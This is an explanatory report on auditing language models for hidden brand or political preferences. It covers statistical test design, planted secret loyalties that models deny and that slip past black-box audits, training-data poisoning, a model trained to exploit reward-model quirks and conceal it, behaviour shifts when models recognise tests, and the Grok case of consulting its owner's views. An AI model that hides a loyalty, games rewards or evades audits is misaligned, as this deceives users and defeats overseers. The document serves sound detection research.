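Suppose a model favors Brand A by 40 points, but only when the user is buying for a hospital, and 1% of the auditor's tasks fit this description. Averaged over all tasks, the preference is 0.4 points. Distinguishing 50.4% from 50% takes about 123,000 choices. If the auditor tests only hospital purchases, Brand A's rate is 90% and the formula gives about ten. (An exact calculation, which is safer with such small numbers, gives 12.)

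An auditor who doesn't know the condition can still avoid most of these extra choices by analyzing each kind of task separately. With 300 kinds of task drawn at random, there is a 95% chance that the preference affects at least one. Thirty choices for each kind, all with different listings, make 9,000 in total and have about an 80% chance of revealing a 90% rate, even with a threshold strict enough for 300 tests. This works only if the condition coincides with a kind of task. For example, if the preference depends on the user's job, the affected cases could be spread thinly over all 300 kinds.

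*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well automated auditors detect a hidden preference without knowing its topic. The audited model was small and showed a preference for the soft drink Fanta when asked about related topics, but hardly ever otherwise. Petri, an AI agent that audits other models through conversation, identified the preference in 33% of 30 sessions. Another agent, AuditBench Investigator, identified it in 17%.

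When the topic is unknown, Talaei and colleagues consider it unreliable to flag a model just because one session finds something. If an auditor wrongly accuses a clean model in 5% of sessions, 30 sessions will produce at least one false accusation 79% of the time.

### Searching through many names

An auditor who tests a long list of possible favored parties will also get false positives. If a model has no preference for any of 500 companies, testing each one at the 5% level will still flag about 25.

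The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each company's result must then be significant at the 0.01% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. Detecting a 55% rate takes about 2,240 choices per company instead of 783, or 1.1 million in total.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less demanding. It allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the flagged names. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure starts with each test's p-value, the chance of a result at least that extreme if there were no preference. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

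$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{500} \times 0.05$$

It then flags the first $k$ companies. If the tenth smallest p-value is 0.001, for example, it flags at least ten companies. Bonferroni would flag only those with p-values of 0.0001 or less. On average, at most 5% of the flagged companies are false alarms, provided that the tests are independent or positively related. Companies that compete for the same purchase don't quite meet this condition, because an agent that chooses one more often must choose others less often.

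A simpler approach is to treat the first round only as a screen and repeat the test for the flagged companies on new tasks. Of 25 false alarms, about one will be flagged again. Retesting on the old tasks would reproduce the chance results that caused the false alarms.

### What a null result rules out

If an auditor finds no sign of a preference, the next step is to work out how large a preference the test could have missed. Suppose a model acts on a hidden loyalty in a share $p$ of runs. The chance of seeing nothing in 30 independent runs is $(1-p)^{30}$. This falls to 5% when

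$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 9.5\%$$

After 0 detections in 30 runs, the true rate could still be nearly 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this upper bound, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a detection. If the 30 runs are ten prompts run three times each, with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same prompt, they provide only as much information as 15 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 18%.

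A selection rate near 50% also needs a confidence interval. If an agent picks Brand A in 52 of 100 independent choices, the 95% interval runs from 42% to 62%. The auditor can't call this agent impartial, because the result is compatible with the 62% rate in the original example.

It helps to decide in advance the largest preference that would be harmless, then check whether the whole interval lies below that size. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, did this in a study of hiring, lending and medical triage. Five models judged applications that differed only in the applicant's name, which suggested a race and gender. After a false-discovery correction, none of the 36 planned comparisons was significant. For rankings, they set the limit at 0.067 positions, the largest penalty an earlier study had found. With extra data, they ruled out a penalty of that size in hiring.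 But the smallest penalties they could detect in lending and triage were 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed there.

An auditor can also plant a known preference and check whether the test detects it. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50 to the triage rankings, their analysis recovered 0.48. At 0.10 it recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. Arcuschin and colleagues used the system prompt to give a model biases that it was supposed to hide, and their method found 34 out of 40. For a shopping agent, an auditor could instruct the model to favor Brand A in a small share of cases, run the full test, and repeat with smaller shares until the test misses the preference.

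### Audits of models known to be loyal

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested auditing methods on models with a secret loyalty to one politician. The loyalty appeared only when a user with extreme views wanted to act in that politician's favor. The three main models encouraged the user in about 70% of these conversations, compared with at most 1% of conversations about other politicians.

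The auditors used five kinds of static test (fixed prompts written in advance). Some were direct questions about the model's loyalties, and others gave the model the first words of a confession to complete. The auditors ran each kind of test 30 times per model at each level of knowledge. The table combines the results from all five kinds for seven models with the loyalty and three without it.

| What the auditors knew | Detections, loyal models | Detections, untrained models |
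|---|---|---|
| Neither the party nor the condition | 0% | 0% |
| The condition only | 0% | 0% |
| The party only | 0–6% | 0% |
| The party and the condition | 1–17% | 0% |

The auditors made 3,150 attempts without knowing which party the models favored, and detected nothing. If the attempts were independent, that result would rule out a rate above about 0.1%, yet the models acted on the loyalty in 70% of relevant conversations. An upper bound calculated from a null result applies only to tasks like the ones tested.

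Lamerton and Roger then gave the auditors both the party and the condition, and repeated the test with each of four other politicians in place of the true one. With 50 runs per name, one of the models showed the loyalty in 18% of runs for the true party and in 4–8% for the substitutes. The difference is in the expected direction, but the true party had nine detections and the closest substitute had four, which could well be chance. The auditors would need about 180 runs per name to distinguish 18% from 8% reliably.

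In conversations with Petri, models without the loyalty sometimes looked loyal. When Petri was given both the party and the condition, it played one of the politician's supporters, frustrated and willing to take extreme action. The smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 conversations, while the loyal model of the same size did so in 8. The untrained model presumably would have encouraged a supporter of almost anyone. An auditor can check this by swapping the politician's name or running the same conversations with a reference model.

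Finding an unknown party this way would take many conversations. With 500 names, 100 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the auditor would need a million. Lamerton and Roger suggest starting with the most plausible candidates.

At a hackathon in July 2026, one participant audited a model that the organizers had given a secret loyalty. The model denied having one when asked directly. The participant then gave it identical business and legal scenarios, changing only the name of the company or other entity. The model recommended strict economic tests and regulatory scrutiny for the control entity, but for the target it made excuses for market concentration and suggested public relations strategies.

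This simplest form of the name swap found a difference that direct questions had missed. But a summary of the audit gives neither the number of runs nor the rate for either name, so we can't tell how much of the difference is chance. The audit also covers only one model, which everyone involved knew to be loyal. An ordinary model might also recommend more scrutiny for one of two real companies, because their reputations can be very different. The audit would be more convincing with several control names and a judge who rated the answers without seeing which name they were about.

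### Tests that look like tests

All these calculations assume that the agent behaves in the test as it would for a user. Two listings in a real shop rarely differ only in brand, so a model may detect that the test pair is unusual.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared obvious and disguised tests. In the obvious version, models ranked four copies of the same application under four names, with ties allowed, and declared a tie every time. The researchers later asked the models what the request had been for, without suggesting answers, and 89% of the replies called it a fairness or bias test.

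The models also declared a tie every time the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the ties may just be the natural answer to otherwise identical applications rather than a sign of a hidden preference. Either way, the obvious version can't measure a preference.

In the disguised version, the applications differed in quality, and each group of names appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. The ties disappeared, and only 2% of the unprompted replies mentioned a fairness test. When the models had to choose the purpose from a set of options, 70% of the replies picked a fairness test. That rose to 74% when the applications had no racial contrast, so the question seems to have suggested the answer. An open question is therefore a better way for an auditor to find out whether an agent noticed the test.

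For the headphones, the auditor could give the listings realistic differences in price and rating and rotate the brand names among them. This takes more runs, because price and rating will decide many of the choices. The names must also be balanced across the listings in every subset that the auditor analyzes. In one subset, Black names seemed to receive ratings 0.32 points lower, but they had appeared on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the gap shrank to 0.01 points.

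Whether models behave differently when they recognize a test is less clear. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on a certain side of a threshold, and most models' estimates leaned toward that side. Telling the models that the prompt was part of an evaluation reduced this bias in almost all of them, and nearly eliminated it in Claude Opus 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting. Betley and colleagues conclude that the models probably hadn't already recognized the test without mentioning it, because then telling them would have changed nothing. But telling them may also have acted as a request to be careful. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) similarly found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt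 drew attention to testing and gender.

However, when researchers made eight open-weight models state in their written reasoning that they were being tested, the models' answers changed very little on four benchmarks. The models may have already settled on an answer, or recognized the test without such a statement. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. This shows that the models' internal activity differed between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the difference affected their behavior.

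An artificial test can also exaggerate a problem. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026) notes that a model may misbehave more if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and less if it thinks someone is testing its alignment. A shopping agent that believes the shop is fake might pick any familiar brand because nothing depends on the choice. Omitting a commercial product's system prompt can have the same effect. When Betley and colleagues added the system prompt that Anthropic uses for its chatbot, the bias in two Claude models fell by more than half.

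The safest test resembles ordinary use. Betley and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst and had the user mention in passing that they might invest in an AI company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was a rival. GPT models showed no such preference for OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. In another test, coding agents graded a file of answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Anthropic's agent gave higher scores to answers labeled as Claude's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's agent did the reverse in one of two datasets.

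### The designs compared

Larger samples reduce chance errors in all of these designs, but not the errors in the last two columns that come from the design itself.

| Design | What it holds fixed | What it misses | Typical false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched items from live search | Requirements met, position | Which input causes the preference | A source with merits that the user didn't ask about |
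| Balanced order | The items and their text | A preference too weak to overcome position | An item that looks good beside its neighbors |
| Name swap | Listings, positions, the rest of the context | Preferences in tasks outside the test | A memory or instruction that praises the party |
| Masked names | Everything except the name | Preferences that need the name | A quality difference between the items |
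| Equalized content | Prices, ratings, wording | Reliance on the name when facts are missing | A mere tiebreaker that looks like a strong preference |
| Equalized tool metadata | Description, schema, program | Preferences tied to a tool's real features | A name that matches a word in the request |
| Saved search results | Queries and candidates | A preference that acts through the search query | Earlier reasoning that already names the party |
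| Half of a factorial | All inputs outside the design | Some interactions between inputs | One interaction that looks like another |
| Search over names and conditions | The wording of each task | Any name or condition not on the list | Luck, in about 5 of every 100 uncorrected tests |
| Automated conversations | Only the auditor's instructions | Conditions that the auditor never tries | A model that would help any party |

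## Telling a planted preference from one learned in ordinary training

Suppose an auditor has balanced the order, equalized the content and swapped the names, and the headphone agent still favors Brand A. Its weights respond to the name, and there are at least three possible explanations. The web text the model learned from may praise Brand A. Training may have rewarded good purchases at a time when Brand A had the better product more often than its rivals. Or somebody may have planted the preference.

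The swap result alone should raise suspicion of planting only slightly. If one model in 1,000 has a planted preference for Brand A, and ordinary training gives 40% of the others a detectable preference for the same brand, then about 400 models will fail the swap, and the chance that any one of them has a planted preference is about 1 in 400. These numbers are invented, but preferences are common, as the live searches by Song and colleagues showed.

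Better evidence of planting would be something that ordinary training rarely produces. A preference that appears only in certain contexts doesn't qualify, because preferences learned in ordinary training also vary with context. A model's denial that it has the preference doesn't qualify either, because models' stated preferences often differ from their choices.

### Text that only describes a tool

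A model can come to prefer a tool just by learning from text about it, as Qwen3-8B did with the language-detection tool in the experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training text as documents of about 1,200 words, in styles such as blog notes, release notes and troubleshooting checklists. Gemini was told to mention the tool's name often and to include its description, either exact or paraphrased. The training was ordinary next-word prediction, with no reward for choosing the tool. The test prompts and settings stayed the same, so only the weights changed.

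The tool's share rose from 0.6% to 12.2% in the first third of the training, stayed there in the second, and ended at 12.8%. More of the same text would probably have added little, so exposure could not produce a dominant favorite, at least in this experiment. Any further training can shift a model's choices a little, so a second run on equally long text about something else would show how much of the rise came from the exposure.

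A marketing department could publish many documents like these online, and an attacker could insert the same documents into a training set. If the model were trained on the same text in the same way in both cases, its weights would be identical.

### Rewards for better products

Developers also train models on comparisons between answers. One common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

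$$L = -\log \sigma\left(k\left[\log\frac{P_w(y^+)}{P_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{P_w(y^-)}{P_0(y^-)}\right]\right)$$

where $P_w$ is the probability under the current weights, $P_0$ is the probability under the starting weights, $k$ is a constant and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The loss $L$ falls when the better answer becomes more likely than it was at the start, relative to the worse one.

The formula doesn't include the reason one answer is better. If the better product usually carries a certain shop's name, the model can reduce $L$ by comparing the products with the request, by choosing the product with that name, or by doing some of both.

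The experiment by Song and colleagues with invented shops used this method. In each training pair, the better product met exactly one more requirement than the other, and that alone determined the label. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the models couldn't learn to choose by position. Even so, if a shop's name had been on the better product in 80% of training pairs, the models later chose that shop in 70–75% of comparisons between equally good products, but they showed no preference if the split had been even.

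Every label in the 80% condition was correct, so checking the examples one by one would reveal nothing wrong. The preference came from the counts, 4,000 pairs to 1,000. Tallying the names would reveal the imbalance, but honest data would show the same imbalance if one shop stocked better products.

Song and colleagues note that their results don't establish why models already preferred certain real shops.

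### Other developers' models

All twelve models in the live searches prefer Walmart, with scores from +11 to +25 points. They come from several competing developers, so a shared cause is more likely than a rogue employee at one of them. Khan and colleagues, who also found strong agreement between models, suggest that the agreement may come from the large collections of web text that developers have in common. Blankenstein and colleagues found similar agreement about tools. Five of the seven models they compared mostly favored and avoided the same ones, while the older GPT-3.5 and ToolLLaMA agreed less with the rest.

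A shared cause may still be deliberate, since someone who plants enough text on the public web could reach every developer that collects it. Preferences may also pass from one model to another, because developers use existing models to judge the answers that new ones learn from. GPT-4o rated the answers for the open model Tulu 3, and Parikh found that this stage of training moved Tulu 3's picks 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends, with a 90% interval of 2 to 14 points. The same kind of test on two OLMo models, whose data had no single judge, found no clear movement. Parikh queried a later release of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers, so its recommendations only approximate the judge's.

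A preference that only one model has deserves a closer look, but it can arise without anyone planting it. In the searches for scholarly papers, Llama-4-Scout scored the website Learn Prompting at +29 points and GPT-5.4-nano scored it at −39. It is hard to imagine who would have planted either preference, so ordinary differences in training seem a better explanation. The site appeared rarely, though, so the scores may not be very precise.

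### The same model before and after a training stage

If the developer kept a checkpoint (a copy of the model) from each stage of training, an auditor can find out when the preference appeared. A preference already present in the base model, which has only been trained to continue text, probably comes from that text. If the preference first appears at a later stage, the likely source is that stage's data or rewards.

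Parikh did this with three series of open models. Parikh gave each model a short list that included the brand models usually name first in a category, such as Nike, and the one they usually recommend, such as Brooks. For Tulu 3, the probability of picking the usually recommended brand over the one usually named first was 54% in the base model, 58% after supervised fine-tuning (training to imitate example answers), and 69% after DPO. In the two OLMo models, DPO raised this probability by 24 and 16 percentage points.

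Parikh searched the DPO data for those brands and found almost none. Among the 260,000 pairs used for the OLMo models, the usually recommended brand appeared in 3 better answers and 1 worse answer to requests for advice in the relevant categories. The shift also went beyond brands. When asked to choose a sauce, the smaller OLMo model gave pesto a probability of 5% before any fine-tuning, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. Parikh suspects that the models picked up a general taste from whichever models judged the answers. If so, a preference for Brooks can arise in a stage whose data hardly mentions running shoes, and searching for the brand's name would wrongly rule out that stage as the source.

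Which training stage appears to cause the shift can also depend on how it is measured. In the smaller OLMo model, the probabilities of the brand names shift at DPO, but counts of the brands it picks in its written answers hardly change until the reinforcement learning that follows. An agent acts on the answers it writes, so an auditor should check those too.

### A control trained on matched data

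A training stage changes many things at once, so comparing the model before and after can't isolate the effect of the suspected examples. To isolate it, the developer needs to train a second copy of the model on the same data, with those examples removed or the names in them balanced.

Song and colleagues' results for Amazon show how much this matters. The table shows how often Tulu-3-8B chose Amazon over a rival when both products met the same requirements. The last three columns are for copies of the model trained on the same products and requests, with Amazon's name on the better product in 50%, 80% or 20% of pairs.

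| Rival | Before training | 50% | 80% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay | 58.0% | 51.1% | 82.2% | 19.3% |
| Etsy | 62.7% | 51.0% | 82.5% | 17.7% |
| AliExpress | 59.5% | 51.0% | 82.4% | 18.4% |

Amazon's share against Etsy rose 19.8 points after the 80% training, from 62.7% to 82.5%. The same training with balanced names would have lowered it to 51.0%, so compared with that control, the imbalance added 31.5 points. The before-and-after comparison misses more than a third of this effect because the rest of the training was reducing the preference at the same time.

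Few people could run this test on a large commercial model. It requires the full training data, a good guess about which examples to change, and enough computing power to repeat at least one training stage. It also requires several runs with different random seeds, since two copies trained on identical data can differ slightly by chance. The result shows how the examples affected the model, but finding out why they were in the data would require other evidence, such as records of who added them and messages about the reason.

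### Comparing two models word by word

The comparisons so far all start with a suspected party. Contrastive decoding can suggest one. It needs two models, one that the auditor trusts and one under suspicion, and looks for text that the trusted model finds much more likely than the suspect does. For a prompt $x$ and a possible answer $y$, the score is

$$\log P_{\text{trusted}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{suspect}}(y \mid x)$$

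Suppose a user asks for a small neural network. The trusted model assigns a 40% probability to an answer in PyTorch, a programming framework, and the suspect assigns it 0.4%, so the score is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6. An answer in the rival framework JAX gets 20% from the trusted model and 80% from the suspect, so its score is about −1.4. Choosing words that raise the score therefore leads to an answer in PyTorch, the framework that the suspect avoids.

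*A new test for if your LLM is subtly manipulating you*, a post on the Rosmine ML Blog, describes a small proof of concept. The author trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 programming requests, rewarding JAX answers and penalizing PyTorch ones, until it used no PyTorch on 50 new requests. With contrastive decoding, the trusted model, Mistral 7B, used PyTorch 2.85 times as often as it did on its own.

This result is promising because it reveals an omission, which a user would find much harder to notice than a recommendation. But Mistral and Qwen come from different companies and differ in many other ways. If an ordinary Qwen3-8B already used PyTorch less than Mistral does, the method would have increased PyTorch's share even if nobody had manipulated the model. Running the method again with the original Qwen3-8B as the suspect would show how much of the increase came from the added training.

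The author also points out that the method can't find the prompts that set off a preference. It is slow, and it needs the probabilities of possible next words, which some companies don't provide.

### Liking a party and acting for it

A shopper can like a brand without caring whether the company makes money. 2vane, in *LoyalLens*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, tries to measure this difference in language models. The test presents decisions that affect a party and fits the formula

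$$y = \alpha + \beta m + \gamma c$$

Here $y$ is how strongly the model's answer favors the party, $m$ is how much the party has at stake, and $c$ is a control variable. The constant $\alpha$ measures liking, and the slope $\beta$ measures how much the model responds to the stakes.

Suppose one agent favors Brand A by the same amount whether the company stands to gain 20 dollars or 20 million. Its $\alpha$ is positive and its $\beta$ is zero. Another agent favors Brand A only slightly when someone is buying a single pair of headphones, but pushes hard for it when an airline is about to order 50,000 pairs. Its $\beta$ is positive, which looks more like loyalty.

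2vane trained loyal models and matched controls on data that differed in only about 120 answer tokens (words or pieces of words). By this measure, the loyal models liked the invented party but didn't respond to its stakes, so a deliberately planted preference looked like a mere taste. Because the measure describes what kind of preference a model has, whatever its origin, an auditor who finds a $\beta$ of zero can't rule out planting.

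In the project's more eye-catching result, a simple classifier used the models' internal activity to tell the loyal model from its control with an AUROC of 1.00, even on prompts unrelated to the party. AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random example from the loyal model above a random one from the control, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.00 is perfect.

A classifier can score perfectly without detecting loyalty, because any two models with different training can differ in their internal activity, and the classifier needs only one reliable difference to separate them. 2vane argues that the 120 tokens must have caused the difference, since the training data was otherwise identical. That is a good argument about the cause, but those tokens may have changed more than the loyalty. The classifier could be picking up a side effect, such as a slightly different tone. If it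 also separates two control models trained with different random seeds, the score of 1.00 is little evidence that it detects loyalty.

The project contrasts its score with the failed audits that Lamerton and Roger reported. The comparison isn't fair, because those auditors had no matched control and the classifier can't be trained without one. A classifier trained for one party also doesn't work for another, so an auditor who suspects a model but doesn't know whom it favors couldn't use this method. The experiments are also small, covering two kinds of model with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, so *LoyalLens* too is best seen as a proof of concept.

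### Searching the training data

If somebody planted a preference through training data, the examples may still be in that data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether auditors could find such data. Their model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, rather than to favor a company. Documents in its training data described 52 invented quirks of these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. The model then learned to exploit the quirks and to hide that it was doing so.

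Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this.

| Team | Access | Found the cause? | Researcher hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
| 3 | Training data and conversations with the model | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | Conversations only | No | More than 70 |

Team 3 is the most informative because it could have used the weights but never did. The team wrote the beginning of the model's answer as if the model were making private notes, then let the model continue. The continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team planned to search the data for those terms, which would have turned up the planted documents. It found them slightly sooner by searching for a fictional person's name that happened to appear in one of them.

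The comparison with team 4 suggests that access to the data made the difference. The comparison isn't conclusive, because there was only one team of each kind and team 4 was made up of different people, from outside Anthropic.

About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the collection (0.01%) were planted, but a search by meaning could still find them. When Marks and colleagues later searched for texts close in meaning to a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors, one of the planted documents was the 20th closest match. Searching for examples of the strange behavior itself usually failed.

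An auditor who suspects a preference for Brand A has an easier start than these teams, because the brand's name is an obvious search term. But a famous brand will also appear in a huge number of texts that nobody planted, so the auditor has to look for unusual patterns, such as hundreds of near-identical reviews from one source, and compare the results with those for similar brands.

The documents in this experiment also stated the key facts outright, which may have made the search unrealistically easy. Song and colleagues produced a strong preference using correctly labeled product comparisons, where a search for suspicious statements would have found nothing. Parikh's search found almost no brands. An empty search therefore doesn't rule out planting.

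Outside researchers can rarely practice on real training data. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its data. Asking the original model to complete a description of its own strange behavior revealed key information in 11.4% of attempts. The same technique almost never worked on the new model after it had learned to resist interrogation, which makes the training data more important.

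### When Grok looked up its owner's views

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the chatbot for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance, then his posts on X, and answered "Israel".

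Grok readily repeated its system prompt when asked, and neither the prompt nor the instructions for its search tool mentioned Musk. This made the simplest explanation, an explicit instruction to consult Musk, less likely. It didn't rule one out, because a product can have instructions that it doesn't reveal.

Grok's behavior changed greatly when Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. It ran several general searches and wrote a long comparison of both sides. In another user's session, it searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". Willison guessed that Grok consulted Musk's views when asked for its own opinion because Grok had information that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. These were single runs and Grok's answers varied, but the results fit his guess better than a fixed rule to follow Musk.

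Four days later, xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement that Fortune (2025) also quoted. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI but, knowing it was Grok 4 by xAI, looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI called this an issue it had investigated and mitigated, so by its account the behavior was unintended.

The company has an interest in giving that account, and would probably have said something similar if an employee had planted the preference. The stronger evidence is that Willison independently reached the same explanation and that anyone who opened Grok's reasoning could see its searches. A secret loyalty requires both intent and concealment, and the public evidence shows neither.

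The case also shows how weights and context can produce a preference together. The system prompt told Grok who had built it, a fact that favors nobody. Grok's weights led it to connect that fact to Musk and treat his views as relevant. Deleting the line about xAI might have stopped the searches, and an experimenter could then have blamed the prompt for a tendency that came largely from training.

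Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, measured a similar effect by changing what models were told about their identity. GPT-4o matched pleasant and unpleasant words with the names of two AI models. With no information about its identity, it favored GPT over Gemini in 52.7% of its matches, which is close to chance. The figure was 94.3% when a one-line system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, and 0.2% when the prompt identified it as Gemini.

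The models preferred whatever name they took to be their own, even the name of an AI model that Lehr and colleagues had invented. To check that the name alone wasn't responsible, the researchers also told models "You are not ChatGPT", and this did not create the same preference for GPT. They found that models also favor their own companies and chief executives, and that the bias extends to evaluations of job candidates.

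The same kind of swap could help explain Grok's behavior. An auditor could tell Grok that another company had built it and ask the same questions. If Grok then looked up that company's chief executive, it would have a general tendency to consult its maker, which ordinary training could easily produce. If it still looked up Musk, the preference would be for him in particular, and planting would become more plausible. Even then, Musk's fame, his many posts on X and Grok's close connection to the site could explain the result, so the auditor should repeat the test with other prominent people who post there.

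xAI's remedy was to add instructions to the system prompt telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This changed the context and left the weights as they were. Anyone who ran the same model with a different system prompt could have seen the searches return.
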